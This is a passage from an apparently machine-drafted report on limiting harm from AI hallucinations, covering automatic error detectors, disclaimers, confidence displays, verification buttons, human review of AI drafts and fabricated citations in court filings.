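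In the study of false success reports, the small classifier caught 72% of the false reports when it flagged 10% of runs. Even this fairly good detector raised one false alarm for every error it caught. Its correct flags therefore made up 5% of all runs, which means that about 7% of runs ended in a false report, close to the 5% in the running example.

False alarms also add up within a long answer. If a check wrongly flags 10% of correct claims, and its mistakes are independent, an answer with seven claims, all correct, has a 52% chance of getting at least one flag (1 − 0.9⁷). An operator who blocked every answer with a flagged claim would lose about half of the correct answers of that length.

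### What a product can do with a flag

The best response to a flag depends largely on what it does to the 95,000 correct answers.

| Response | The 40,000 wrong answers | The 95,000 correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Block the answer | Users don't see them | Users lose them |
| Rewrite it | Some become correct | Some may become wrong |
| Search again | New evidence exposes some of the errors | Most survive, after a delay |
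| Mark the sentence | Users see them with a warning | Users see them with a needless warning |

Blocking would cut the error rate among the remaining answers from 5% to about 1.2%, but it would also block 2.4 correct answers for each error. Under the threshold rule from the section on declining, blocking is worthwhile only if an error does more than 2.4 times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

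Rewriting keeps more answers but needs some protection against false alarms. Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* describes the method used in the company's software, which drafts medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. One model checks each claim in the draft against the transcript and explains any problem. A second system then corrects the claim, deletes it or dismisses the flag as a false alarm. In the company's example, a patient says that they take Prozac, then corrects this to Lexapro. The draft lists Prozac, and the software corrects it.

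Searching again works well as a second stage, because the expensive check runs on only 135,000 answers instead of a million. If a second model with web search performed on these answers as Claude did on the planted errors, and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, it would flag about 32,000 of the wrong answers and 15,000 of the correct ones. About 68% of the answers flagged by both checks would then be wrong, so blocking them would also block about one correct answer for every two errors. The real result would probably be worse, since both checks may be less accurate on the same obscure subjects.

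Marking a sentence doesn't remove any answers, but about 70% of the marks would be on correct answers. The benefit depends on how users react to the marks, which the next section covers.

### Results from live products

The delivery company DoorDash uses a two-stage check in a support chatbot for its drivers. The first stage compares the wording of a reply with the company's help articles. If the reply is not similar enough, a language model checks whether the articles support it and whether it follows company policy. DoorDash first tried a more sophisticated check but found it too slow and expensive. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a collection of case studies, the system reduced hallucinations by 90% and severe compliance problems by 99%.

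That summary leaves out how DoorDash counted hallucinations and how many good replies the check blocked. A reply that copies a help article but changes one number could also pass the first stage without reaching the language model, because it would look very similar to the article. Even if the 90% figure is right, it may not apply to chatbots that answer questions on any subject, which are much harder to check than one that answers from a fixed set of articles.

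Abridge's system was in use at more than 150 health systems by August 2025, according to HLTH's *Abridge Outlines Approach to Eliminating AI Hallucinations in Clinical Notes* (2025). On the company's own test set, its detector caught 97% of unsupported claims, compared with 82% for GPT-4o. Abridge gives no false-alarm rate, so the two detectors can't be compared fairly, because a detector can catch more errors by flagging more claims. It also gives no error rate for notes in actual use. Clinicians review every note before it enters a patient's record, so the company could have counted how often they still found unsupported claims.

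*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a more careful trial that set the rules for judging the results in advance. The check ran on a live AI agent system for 12 days and flagged nothing, so the share of correct flags could not be calculated. It also ran only once a day, so it could not have stopped an error before the user saw it.

None of these three accounts gives both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for answers in live use. An operator could measure both by running a check for a few weeks without acting on its flags, and having people grade a random sample of flagged and unflagged answers.

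### Errors caught and answers lost

The results of Obeso and colleagues on long answers suggest that, at a 10% false-alarm rate, a check would flag between 19,500 (semantic entropy) and 36,000 (the best probe) of the hypothetical service's 50,000 daily errors. Blocking every flagged answer would also block 95,000 correct ones a day. These figures are rough because the researchers scored single names and dates, not whole answers. Checking the flagged answers again with web search could considerably reduce the number of correct answers blocked, but it would also let some of the flagged errors through.

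Some checks need much more time and computation than others. Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured a delay of 2 milliseconds for a check on word probabilities and 111 milliseconds for SAPLMA. Probes such as SAPLMA also need thousands of labelled examples. To use semantic entropy with ten repeated answers, the service would have to write ten million extra answers a day.

There is good evidence that automatic checks can find many errors in prepared tests, and that agreement checks miss errors the model repeats. The evidence for current products is weak. Even the 2026 comparisons mostly used small open models or commercial models that newer versions have since replaced, and companies that run checks in live products have not published enough to show how well those checks work.

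## Warnings, stated uncertainty and verification buttons

When software marks a doubtful sentence instead of blocking it, or a company places some other notice on or around an AI answer, the reader has to decide how to respond. Wrong answers stay on the screen, so a notice helps only if readers disbelieve or check them without rejecting too many correct ones.

| Notice | Example | What a reader can learn from it about the answer's truth |
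|---|---|---|
| Standing disclaimer | "This assistant can make mistakes" under the text box | Nothing about this answer, since every answer has the same notice |
| Stated confidence | "I'm not sure, but…" or "85% confident" | How likely the answer is to be right, if the system is well calibrated |
| Source links | A link after a sentence | Where to check the claim, but not whether the page supports it |
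| Verification button | A button that looks for supporting evidence | The result of a check, which may itself be wrong |
| AI label | "Written by AI" | Nothing directly, only what wrote the text |

Readers can't use a notice that appears on every answer to tell which answers are wrong. If a disclaimer only made some readers disregard the answer it came with, the hypothetical service's users would lose nineteen correct answers for each error avoided, the same ratio as if the service declined questions at random. A disclaimer can improve on that ratio only if it makes readers check answers, or if they heed it mainly when an answer already looks doubtful.

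### Standing disclaimers

Experiments have found little sign that disclaimers make people check. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues showed 1,417 people in Germany AI-written search answers about the 2024 European elections. They varied the answers' topic and accuracy, and whether they cited sources or included a disclaimer urging verification. The disclaimer did not make participants significantly more likely to choose to verify an answer. The content mattered more, and people were more likely to verify an answer they already doubted. The experiment measured whether people intended to verify, which is easier than actually verifying, so disclaimers had a good chance to show an effect.

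The wording of a disclaimer also seems to matter little. In three experiments with AI-generated scientific information, *Always Check Important Information!* found that the type of disclaimer did not affect how people perceived the text. In one of them, describing AI's limitations instead of its strengths did not make the text less credible to readers.

Most studies that count disclaimers are in medicine. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released between 2022 and 2025 the same 500 medical questions, three times each. They counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The decline is probably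 real because all the models got the same questions, but the 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Their figures for medical images are less consistent. They report an average disclaimer rate of 1.05% for 2025, but their results for the four models of that year average about 10%. The difference comes from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which added disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image.

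Later audits give very different totals, largely because they count different things. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) counted advice to see a doctor together with disclaimers. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) counted the two separately in 41 models' answers about mental health.

| Audit | Answers | States that it is not a doctor or not qualified | Advises seeing a professional |
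|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, models from 2025 | General medical questions | 0.97% | Not counted |
| Reis, July 2025 | 908 answers to patients' questions | Not reported separately | 97% |
| Flathers and colleagues, 2026 | 35,055 answers on mental health | 11% | 85% |

Twenty-one of the 41 models included a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91%, so the 11% figure does not show that disclaimers have returned. The three GPT-5.6 models almost never included one. The rate also depends heavily on the choice of questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a disclaimer in 80.7% of its mental health answers in the audit by Sharma and colleagues, but in only 4% to 24% in the newer audit, depending on whether the question came from a clinician, a caregiver or a patient.

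Referrals to professionals are now much more common than disclaimers. Flathers and colleagues found them in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers and 66% of answers to clinicians. These counts were made by an AI model, which found referrals in 85% of a checked sample where people found them in 74%, so the true rates may be lower. The referrals fit the companies' written policies. Under OpenAI's guidelines, its models should give medical information without definitive advice and direct users to licensed professionals, according to *Directional AI Advice* (2026). The guidelines also list protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as an objective.

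When nearly every answer comes with a referral, patients can learn little from the referral about whether the answer is right. Reis did find stronger referrals for more urgent symptoms, which is useful, but the urgency of a symptom does not show whether the answer about it is correct. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* compared disclaimers with errors in ten invented cases. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with a disclaimer had almost no correlation with the share that were potentially harmful. Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate, but patients could not have used those disclaimers to identify the potentially harmful answers.

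The loss of disclaimers has therefore probably done less harm than one would expect from the figures. The audits also tested models through the developer interface, so they did not count any standing notice in the chatbot apps. Live Science's *Rectal garlic insertion for immune support* reports that most language models carry a warning against relying on them for medical advice, but over 40 million people a day still ask ChatGPT medical questions.

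### Labels for AI-written text

A label saying that AI wrote a text has the same weakness as a disclaimer, because it appears on true and false statements alike. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested the effect of such a label in an experiment with 4,927 American adults. Participants read identical search answers on nine subjects, including inflation and vaccines. The researchers told some participants that AI had written the answers and showed them to the others as ordinary search results.

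On average, people trusted the text less and were less willing to share it when they believed that AI had written it. The evidence for the fall in trust is fairly weak, because it was the only result whose statistical significance changed when the researchers reanalysed their data with a different method. When the results were separated by subject, the fall was significant only for inflation. Both groups read the same text, so the lower trust was a reaction to the label and not to any error. The label therefore made readers' judgement worse wherever the text was accurate.

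In another experiment, 1,502 American adults read health advice from a human nurse, a specialised AI nurse or ChatGPT. They trusted the human nurse more, but PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* reports that trust depended most on how intuitive the advice seemed. An AI label would then give little protection against errors that sound right, where protection is most needed.

The claim that AI labels protect readers from errors therefore has little support. In a chatbot, a label adds nothing, because users already know they are talking to an AI. A label is more useful once the text has left the chatbot. An editor who receives a labelled draft knows that its dates may not have been checked and can check them, though the protection then comes from the editor's work. The section on legal responsibility covers the EU's labelling duty.

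### Stated confidence

Stated confidence can differ from one answer to the next, unlike a disclaimer or a label. It is useful only if it matches how often the system is right and readers understand it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) uses the term "calibration gap" for the difference in reliability between a model's own confidence and people's confidence in its answers. For instance, a model may give its answer a 60% chance of being right but write it so fluently that readers assume 90%.

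In the largest test of such indicators, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong. The wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose of 500 milligrams twice daily instead of 100. Depending on their group, participants saw a label for high or low confidence, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach", or no indicator.

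Among the people who saw a confidence indicator, average ratings of accuracy on a five-point scale were as follows.

| Comparison | Average rating |
|---|---|
| High or low confidence shown | 3.77 or 3.62 |
| Answer right or wrong | 3.77 or 3.62 |

The indicator moved people's ratings by 0.15 points, about as much as the truth of the answer did. The researchers found no sign that its effect depended on whether the answer was right, so high confidence made wrong answers more believable too. Low confidence was a weak warning, since answers marked that way still scored well above the midpoint of 3. Ratings were also often no different from those of the group with no indicator.

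Interviews with eight chatbot users may explain part of this. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One believed high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so the user didn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

People's decisions matter more than their ratings. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants could open links or search the web before choosing between two possible answers. One group saw no uncertainty information, another saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a third saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw uncertain words shaded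 red.

| Display | Followed the chatbot when it was right | Followed it when it was wrong | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| A score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed how many questions people got right. Shading words made people agree with the chatbot more often overall, perhaps because the unshaded words then seemed reliable. With 48 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. The confidence scores may also have been poor, because the researchers deliberately did not select for good ones and models are often confident when they are wrong. The experiment therefore tested only the kind of scores that are easily available today, and better ones might help.

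Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but…" made people rely less on wrong answers, while "there is an uncertainty, but…" was less effective. Doubt may be easier to understand when it is expressed in the first person.

Poorly calibrated confidence scores do measurable harm. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people relied on wrong advice from an overconfident AI system at a rate of 41%, compared with 28% when the system's confidence was well calibrated. Help from the overconfident system raised accuracy by 7.2%, and help from the well-calibrated one raised it by 11.9%, so overconfidence removed about two fifths of the benefit. Only 26% of the people using the overconfident system noticed the problem, so operators have to correct miscalibrated scores before displaying them.

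Readers who simply disbelieved every marked sentence described in the previous section would lose as many correct answers per error avoided as they would with blocking, so marks are worthwhile only if they lead people to check. Experiments disagree on how people react to marks. Li and Aral found that colouring text by the model's confidence lowered trust, even when green marked the confident parts and orange the uncertain ones. An earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite found that highlighting uncertain parts reduced reliance on wrong answers but also led people to reject more correct ones.

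### Source links

Links make answers easier to check, but they also make readers trust the answers more before checking them. Li and Aral gave some participants AI search answers with references, some valid and others invented, broken or otherwise invalid. Both kinds increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and the researchers found no difference between their effects. In the election experiment, Knor and colleagues found that citing sources did not make people more likely to verify, and that highly credible sources made them less likely to. Readers seem to take a respectable link as proof, but the Oumi test showed that the linked page often doesn't support the whole answer.

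How often people open the links depends heavily on the setting. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, participants who saw no uncertainty clicked a link on 55.7% of the questions. That is probably close to an upper limit, because they were paid, the questions were hard and the screen displayed the checking tools prominently. Displaying a score for each reasoning step reduced the figure to 31.8%, so a detailed display of uncertainty can evidently take the place of checking. The size of this effect is less certain than its direction, because the paper's separate rates for right and wrong answers imply an even lower figure for the group that saw the scores.

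In ordinary use, people probably open far fewer links. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) observed 22 people doing four search tasks each and found that they checked almost nothing when they used only the chatbot. In *A new era of online search*, a study of 1,526 Americans, people using ChatGPT relied significantly less on original web sources than people using Google. Even so, they were faster and more likely to find the right answer on average. When Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. The companies could use their own records to determine how often people open links. Li and Aral point out that only search companies can run such experiments on live products, and think the companies are unlikely to publish the results.

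Opening a source does not guarantee a better decision either. In the 88 searches observed in *Blending Queries and Conversations*, using at least one way of checking correlated at 0.03 with answering correctly. The margin of error is at least 0.2 either way, and people may check more on harder questions, which would hide a benefit. Yazan (2026) found that consulting additional AI sources predicted higher accuracy, while ordinary web search did not. In the medical experiment, the chatbot was right on half of the questions, but participants who saw no uncertainty display got about two thirds right, so their own knowledge and checking together corrected some of its errors.

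### Verification buttons

A button can do the checking for readers who would not open a source themselves. The main experiment on this is by Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify* (2026). They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose a question from a list and received a false answer, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The assistant's style was either highly conversational or less so. The researchers combined each style with four versions of the screen:

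- no means of verification
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a button that people had to click to continue
- a button that people could click if they wanted to

The researchers randomly assigned people to the eight combinations, so each combination had about 60 people and each version of the screen had about 120.

People found the false answers more credible when the assistant was more conversational. The journal abstract attributes this to people believing less strongly that machines are mechanical and incapable of judgement, but an earlier conference abstract of the same experiment attributes it to a stronger sense of dealing with someone present. The cause is therefore less certain than the effect on trust. Yazan similarly found that a warm style made people agree more with a chatbot when it was wrong.

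The warning icon did not lower trust. In a Penn State University account, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) reports that trust fell only among people who clicked a button. When the click was optional, nearly half clicked, which would be somewhat under 60 people.

Comparing people who clicked the verification button with people who didn't can't isolate the button's own effect, because the people who clicked chose to do so. Someone who already doubts that ginger cures cancer is more likely to click, and would have trusted the answer less even without the button. In other studies, Knor and colleagues found that doubt makes people verify, and Yazan found that the decision to verify depends mainly on how much people trusted chatbots beforehand.

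The required click avoids this problem because people were randomly assigned to it. If those people trusted the answer less than people with no button, the click must have caused the difference. The journal abstract attributes the drop in credibility to "acting on the verification affordance", which covers both required and voluntary clicks. McVerry doesn't separate them either. The combined result is consistent with a real effect of clicking, but self-selection could explain part of it.

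The optional button also allows a fair comparison if researchers compare everyone who had it with everyone who did not. Suppose a click lowers trust by one point and half the people click. The group's average should then fall by half a point. If clicking had no effect and the clickers were already more sceptical, the average would not fall.

Every answer in the experiment was false, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement, and a button that made people suspicious of everything would have done just as well. A test for a real product would have to include correct answers and measure how many of them people rejected after clicking. It would also have to run for longer, because each participant asked only one question, and someone who has to click before every answer for a month may stop reading the result.

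### How many errors readers would catch

Standing disclaimers, warning icons and AI labels cost almost nothing to display, but there is no good evidence that they would stop a measurable number of the hypothetical service's 50,000 daily errors. In the medical experiment, confidence displays did not improve people's decisions, and people made worse decisions with overconfident displays than with well-calibrated ones.

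A verification button could do more. If readers used it on half of all answers, as in the health experiment, and the check performed as well as Claude 4 Sonnet did on planted errors (81% caught, 15.8% false alarms), it would catch about 20,000 wrong answers a day and wrongly flag about 75,000 correct ones. If readers used it on only 5% of answers, the figures would be about 2,000 and 7,500. The ratio would improve if readers checked wrong answers more often, which is plausible because doubt leads people to check. At *HalluHard*'s prices, the searches for half a million checks a day would cost about $5,500.

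Several large experiments randomly assigned people to different notices, so the evidence on how notices affect trust is fairly strong. The evidence on whether they help people avoid errors is much weaker, because most of these experiments measured ratings or intentions instead of decisions, and none tested a notice on a live product with the mostly correct answers that users normally get.

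## Human review before an answer is used or published

A verification button lets the reader decide whether to check an answer. An organisation can instead require a lawyer, doctor or editor to check an AI draft before a court, patient or newspaper reader sees it. The reviewer can correct errors as well as block them, but only the errors they notice.

### What the reviewer has to check

A model's false statements usually have the same grammar, tone and format as its true ones, so a reviewer can't rely on careful reading alone and has to check the draft against other sources. In AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), the French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin explains that legal citations are easy to fake because they always follow the same format. No lawyer knows every past case, so the only way to tell whether a cited case exists is to look it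 up.

Some errors in a legal brief take much more work to find than others.

| Error | What the reviewer has to do |
|---|---|
| The cited case does not exist | Look up the citation |
| The case is real but the quotation is invented | Search the decision for the quoted words |
| The case is real but does not support the argument | Read the decision |
| The brief leaves out a case that goes against it | Repeat some of the research |

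Software can do the first two checks, but the other two need a person who understands the argument. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for the first two from the Free Law Project, an American non-profit. Omissions are also a problem in medicine. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes from speech, warns that they may be particularly hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

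*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer whose brief, opposing lawyers told the court, contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. He admitted that he had revised it with an AI tool without verifying the citations, and filed a new version the next day. The new version removed the quotation marks but still described the cases wrongly. He almost certainly knew the risk, since according to Brinsa he led the AI subcommittee at his firm, which already had an AI policy and had trained over 200 staff. The judge made him pay $2,500 himself.

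### Why reliable systems are hard to review

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people may overlook signs of an error or assume the system's judgement is better than their own.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested rating from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

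Reviewers will often see ten correct answers before their first error. The chance of this is 60% at a 5% error rate and 90% at a 1% error rate. Errors also take longer to find as the system improves. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each answer and misses nothing would find an error every 40 minutes on average at a 5% error rate, and every 3 hours and 20 minutes at 1%.

Attention probably drops under those conditions, but the experiments described here can't show by how much, because they used error rates between 12% and 50%. People also defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

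### Experiments with doctors

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. CORA, a system that retrieves medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then showed them its answer and sources, and they could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

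The published counts also make it possible to separate the questions that CORA got right from those it got wrong.

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Doctors right before seeing it | Doctors right after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |

The doctors ended up with the right answer on about a third of the questions CORA got wrong, although they had been right on about half of those questions on their own. They also gave a wrong final answer on 67 questions that CORA had got right. If they had accepted all of its answers, their accuracy would have been 87.5%. The doctors benefited from CORA, but their review made its answers less accurate overall.

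Doctors were more likely to give up a correct answer when they thought CORA's sources supported its wrong one. In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. Doctors who saw no support in CORA's sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 of these cases, while those who thought at least one source supported CORA kept theirs in 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the doctors judged the support themselves, so some may have seen support because they already found the answer convincing. Still, a reviewer who only glances at a citation may do worse than one who has no citation.

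*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors chose the correct main diagnosis 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with unaltered recommendations, the doctors given errors were right on only about 62% of the other three. Trained doctors were therefore still misled by the errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

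*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial of a remedy, gave 72 trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each case, based on the average of three models from different developers. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a margin of error of about six points. If all of the gain came from the three cases with wrong recommendations, it was about 15 points on those cases.

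This result is better than those of most confidence displays in the previous section. The ratings came from other models, which may have made them more informative than a model's confidence in its own answer. The doctors also had the expertise to act on a warning. The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the case ratings together, so it doesn't show which helped.

### Fabricated material in court filings

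Courts provide the best public record of failed review, because judges describe the errors in written decisions. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, two lawyers had used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief citing at least six cases that did not exist. When the court questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

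Charlotin has collected such decisions since April 2025 in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It held 149 cases in June 2025, according to eDiscovery Today (2025). A year later it held about 1,600, of which 1,116 were from the United States. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the worldwide total was 2,334 by November 23, 2026.

Charlotin's database normally includes a case only if a court found, or at least implied, that a party relied on material an AI system made up. It also includes some cases in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It leaves out fake citations that no court noticed and those that a lawyer caught before filing. It therefore records failures of review but can't show how often review succeeds.

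Many of the people in the database had no lawyer to review their filings. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American cases listed in October 2026 and found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

This growth does not show that lawyers became more careless or that AI systems became less accurate. The number of recorded cases is roughly

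(AI-assisted filings) × (share with an error that survives review) × (share of those that a court writes about and Charlotin finds).

If AI-assisted filings tripled while the share with an error that reviewers missed fell by half, the number of filings with such errors would still rise by 50%. AI use has grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for fabricated cases, so they probably find more of them.

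The count may now be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Delayed recording probably explains part of this decline. The 2026 cases total 1,390, which leaves 944 from earlier years, but the database held only about 712 cases at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin apparently added about 230 of these older cases later, so the figures for recent quarters are likely to rise too.

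Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools. But UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which specialised legal research tools that use retrieval still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. The database could also shrink if errors shifted from invented cases to misdescribed real ones, which judges are less likely to notice.

### Whether sanctions make lawyers check

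Judges have responded with fines, orders to pay the other side's costs and bans from practising before a court. Vaquill found dollar figures for some of the American lawyers' cases, and the median amount was $3,000 and the largest $110,204, including fee awards. Only 116 of the 587 cases led to a recorded professional sanction. A federal judge in Mississippi fined four lawyers a total of $8,000 and barred two of them from the district court for two years after lawyers on both sides of a case cited non-existent decisions.

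The early fines did not stop the growth in cases, which rose among American lawyers from 4 in the year of *Mata* to 207 two years later. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has also persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. Without sanctions, though, there might have been more cases.

The database could help separate the effect of sanctions from that of better models. Better models should reduce errors by both lawyers and people representing themselves, but only lawyers risk suspension or damage to their careers. If lawyers' cases fell faster than those of people representing themselves, sanctions would be a likely reason. The quarterly totals can't show this because they combine the two groups.

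Some lawyers fail to check even after a warning. In a Louisiana case that AFP describes, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge then found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. The clerk's review had caught fabrications in the first draft, but Claude's corrections also needed checking.

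When a lawyer files an AI draft without checking it, opposing lawyers and judges have to check it instead. In October 2026, a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Opposing lawyers are good reviewers because they have the training to find errors and a reason to look for them, but most AI drafts have no opponent to review them.

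### Reports, research papers and news

The software developer Willison (2025) noted on his blog that the consultancy Deloitte had admitted using generative AI to help produce a report for the Australian government, which had cost 440,000 Australian dollars. The report contained several errors, including references to academic work that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, spotted the errors after publication. Deloitte agreed in October 2025 to refund part of its fee, and repaid the final instalment.

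The false references misled readers about the evidence behind the report, whether or not its conclusions were right. Rudge knew the field, so he could recognise that some of the cited works did not exist. A reviewer without that knowledge would have had to look up each one. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of…* (Hale, 2026) describes a similar failure at another large consultancy eight months later.

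Reviewers often miss invented references in research papers too, even though papers normally go through more review than consultants' reports. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audits 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone. Journals and the moderators of preprint sites, where researchers post papers before formal review, caught only a fraction of them. Peer reviewers mainly judge a paper's methods and argument, and few have time to look up every reference.

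A news editor can ask to see the recording or transcript behind a quotation. Willison (2026) quotes a New York Times correction explaining that a remark the paper had attributed to Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian Conservative leader, was an AI-generated summary of his views. The summary may have been fair, so an editor who only asked whether it sounded like Poilievre might not have caught the error.

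### When checking takes as long as writing

Review is worthwhile for the organisation only if drafting with AI and checking the draft together take less time than writing without AI. A lawyer who reads every cited decision in full, for example, may save little time on research.

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much editing AI drafts would need by comparing them with replies that clinicians had written to 300 real patient messages. When three small models were given simple instructions, 7% of the content in their drafts matched the clinician's reply, and the matching parts covered 26% of that reply. A clinician who wanted to send the same reply would have to delete nearly all of the draft and write about three quarters of the reply themselves. Training the models on past conversations raised the matching share of the draft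 to 15% but reduced the share of the reply it covered to 16%.

Not all of these differences are errors, because two good doctors may answer the same patient differently. Larger models may also do better. But the results suggest why Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) warns that editing a draft may take longer than writing the reply.

Clinicians often ignore AI-drafted replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York City, who used 19.4% of the drafts they received. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that got no reply, so staff had more to read.

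Checking is more worthwhile when the reviewer already knows what the text should contain. According to *For the record*, human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words often make no sense in context, so they are probably easier to spot than invented statements that read fluently. In simulations of newer systems that draft whole notes, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each note.

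### Errors caught and hours spent

Reviewing all of the hypothetical service's million daily answers at two minutes each would take about 33,000 hours, or the work of nearly 4,200 people on eight-hour shifts. At $30 an hour, that would cost $1 million a day. Two minutes would also be too short to check several claims against their sources. Review can therefore cover only selected uses, such as court filings, published articles and medical decisions, or the early stage of a new service, as in the Utah prescribing pilot described in the next section.

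Automatic flags can direct reviewers to the most doubtful answers. The detector in the section on automatic checks flagged 135,000 answers a day, of which 40,000 were wrong. Reviewing only the flagged answers would take 4,500 hours a day, instead of 33,000 for all answers. If reviewers repaired a third of the errors, as the doctors who used CORA did, they would correct about 13,000 answers a day, with about 20 minutes of work for each correction. If they did as well as the reviewers of speech-recognition notes, they would correct about 35,000. But the doctors also spoiled about 10% of CORA's correct answers. At that rate, reviewers would spoil about 10,000 of the 95,000 correct answers that the detector flagged each day.

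Randomised trials with doctors provide fairly strong evidence that wrong AI advice misleads trained professionals. The evidence on how many errors reviewers catch in everyday work is weak, because the trials were small and used prepared cases with many errors, and the court database counts only failures. An organisation could measure how many errors its own reviewers catch by adding known errors to some of the drafts they check, as long as it removed any they missed before the drafts went out.

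## Restricting, staging and withdrawing deployments

Reviewers can check only a small share of a large service's output, so an operator can also limit the damage by deciding which questions the system answers, how quickly it reaches more people and when to switch it off. These controls apply to whole subjects or features, whereas abstention depends on the system's confidence in a single answer. An operator can use them when it knows that too many answers are wrong, even if it can't tell which ones.

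### Refusing questions about an election

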